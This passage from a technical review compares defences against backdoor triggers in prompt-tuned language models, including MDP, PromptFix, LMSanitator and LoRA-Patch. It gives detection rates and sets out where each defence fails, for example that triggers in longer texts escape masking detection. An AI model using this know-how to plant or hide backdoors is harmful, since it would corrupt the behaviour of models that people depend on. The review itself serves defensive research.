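D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. MDP then replaces a random token in x with a mask and computes the distances again. The Kendall rank coefficient measures how well the anchors keep their order from nearest to farthest. After repeating this with different masks, MDP rejects the input if the coefficient varies by more than a threshold.

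The researchers also tried a simpler measure without anchors, the variation in the probability of the predicted class. Against one attack on SST-2, it missed 55.5% of triggered inputs, compared with 4.8% for the version with anchors.

A theorem in the paper describes the attacker's dilemma in a simplified setting with a two-word vocabulary and one anchor. An input has n tokens, one of which is the trigger. Masking each token in turn gives n versions, and the trigger still works in all but one. If the distance to the anchor changes by Δ when the trigger disappears, the standard deviation across the n versions is at least

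Δ √(n − 1) / n

The attacker escapes detection only by keeping this below the threshold, which limits Δ and therefore how strongly the trigger can affect the prediction.

The formula also implies that triggers are harder to detect in longer texts, a weakness the paper does not discuss. For the same Δ, the standard deviation is 0.22Δ in a text of 20 tokens but 0.07Δ in one of 200, because a random mask is less likely to land on the trigger in the longer text. The texts in the experiments averaged between 10 and 24 words, so emails and long film reviews could be considerably harder.

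The researchers tested MDP on five datasets, using RoBERTa-large with trained soft prompts. They allowed it to reject 5% of clean training inputs. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each defence failed to reject, averaged over the datasets.

| Trigger | MDP | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 4.6% | 20.7% |
| Neutral sentence | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Word combination, planted in the lower layers | 5.4% | 17.2% |
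| Word with an altered word vector | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Several words together in a natural sentence | 2.5% | 55.2% |

MDP misses the fewest triggered inputs in 22 of the 25 combinations of attack and dataset, though the paper claims it does so in all of them. On SUBJ, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is subjective, ONION missed 7.4% and 4.1% of triggered inputs under two of the attacks, compared with 10.9% and 10.3% for MDP. The two defenses rejected clean inputs at similar rates in these cases.

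Part of MDP's advantage comes from the soft prompt, which the user can also train to keep clean predictions stable under masking. With prompts made of ordinary words, MDP missed an average of 31% of sentence triggers, the same as ONION in the main test. MDP improved with more examples, and 16 per class were often enough for good results.

As with PSIM, the attacks in these tests tie triggers to known classes. The researchers describe extending MDP to BToP as ongoing work. Masking should in principle expose BToP, since the predefined vector appears at the blank that MDP examines.

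### Training a prompt to counter the trigger

The defences above catch triggered inputs one at a time and leave the backdoor working. *PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a prompt that should make the model answer correctly even when a trigger is present. Clean data contains no triggers to train against, so PromptFix creates its own substitute for triggered data.

It adds two sets of soft tokens to a frozen model. The *trigger tokens* t imitate the attacker's trigger, and the *fixing prompt* p counteracts them. If y is the correct class of a clean input x, and y\* is the class the attacker wants, the objective is

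min_p E[ w L(f(p ⊕ x), y) − min_t L(f(p ⊕ t ⊕ x), y\*) ]

Here f is the frozen model, L is the loss, ⊕ joins sequences and w sets the balance. The inner minimisation searches for the tokens that most reliably produce the attacker's class despite the current prompt. The outer one searches for a prompt that stops even those tokens from producing that class, while keeping clean inputs correctly classified.

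In practice, PromptFix alternates between training the trigger t to produce y\* with the prompt p fixed, and training p to produce the correct class y on inputs that contain t, with t fixed. The second stage is stricter than the formula, which would also reward a change from one wrong class to another. Once the prompt has blocked the most obvious form of the backdoor, PromptFix can search for what remains.

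With only a few examples, p could easily overfit and damage the classifier. PromptFix therefore adds a penalty

L_CLS = MSE(φ(x), φ(p ⊕ x))

where φ is the output at the special token. This keeps the output for clean text close to what it was without the prompt. The reference is the poisoned model itself, which behaves normally on clean text, so the user does not need an untampered copy. PromptFix also stops adjusting the prompt once the loss on imitated triggers is low enough compared with the model's ordinary loss on the same text.

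The paper's full objective, which includes this penalty, has a plus sign before the inner minimum. Taken literally, this would train the prompt to help the trigger. The formula above and the published algorithm do the opposite, so the plus sign is evidently a misprint.

Each token of the imitation trigger is a weighted average of the vectors of real words, which ties it to the vocabulary without forcing it to be an actual word. The fixing prompt can take any values. Earlier removal methods, such as DBS, tried to recover the trigger's exact wording and then retrained the model on it. The words they recovered were only remotely related to the true triggers, and retraining the whole model on a few examples risks overfitting.

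Zhang and colleagues report that PromptFix lowers attack success about as much as existing removal methods, or more, and preserves more of the model's accuracy when data is scarce. They also report good results when the available data comes from a different domain. This fits the earlier evidence that a prefix can suppress an unwanted skill when training penalises that skill.

The algorithm may be harder to apply to inherited, task-agnostic backdoors because it takes the attacker's class as an input, which someone who has just downloaded a backbone doesn't know. Trying each class is easy for a two-class filter but takes more computation for a task with many classes. If six planted triggers lead to several different classes, the user would also need one prompt that counters all of them.

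The search for trigger tokens may have the same problem that Wei and colleagues found with PICCOLO, since it also looks for an input that produces a chosen class. It has more freedom because it does not have to produce real words. But if it converges on an accidental weakness of the model, the prompt will learn to correct that weakness and may leave the planted trigger working. A low loss on the imitated trigger therefore does not show that the real one has stopped working.

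LMSanitator might supply better imitations. It stores the seven inserted vectors that produced each suspicious output, and a user could train a prompt to classify correctly when those vectors are present. This approach would detect the backdoor by its signature and use prompt tuning to suppress it without changing the backbone.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | Assumption about the trigger | Data | Access to the model |
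|---|---|---|---|
| LMSanitator | It produces a fixed output vector | About 2,000 clean sentences, without labels | Output vectors and gradients |
| PSIM | It produces one class with high confidence and is absent from the user's texts | The user's training texts | Gradients and class probabilities |
| MDP | Masking one token can disable it | About 16 examples per class | Word probabilities at the blank, and gradients to train the prompt for stability |
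| ONION | It makes the text less natural | Some clean text to set the threshold | None, but it needs a separate language model |
| PromptFix | Soft tokens can imitate it, and the user can specify or try the attacker's class | A few labelled examples per class | Output vectors and gradients |

Anyone who adapts an open backbone can usually meet the access and data requirements. The assumption about the trigger is harder to satisfy, because the user doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect. LMSanitator's tests cover attacks that map the trigger to a fixed output vector, while those of PSIM and MDP cover attacks that map it to a fixed class. Protecting against both would mean combining defences and accepting the false alarms of each.

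The problem is easier when the backbone is trustworthy and only an add-on is suspect. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defends a trusted model against a LoRA adapter from an unknown source. It compares the model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests, with and without the adapter. In each layer, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages gives a direction associated with refusal, and poisoned adapters shift this direction more than a clean one does. The defence adds vectors to the last eight layers to steer the model back towards the trusted model's direction, without changing any weights.

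On Llama-3-8B, the patch reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 76.8% to 39.0%, while fine-tuning the adapter on clean data left it at 78.4%. Building the patch took about 15 seconds. But the method needs a trusted model as a reference, and Huo and colleagues state that it does not cover backdoors already in the base model.
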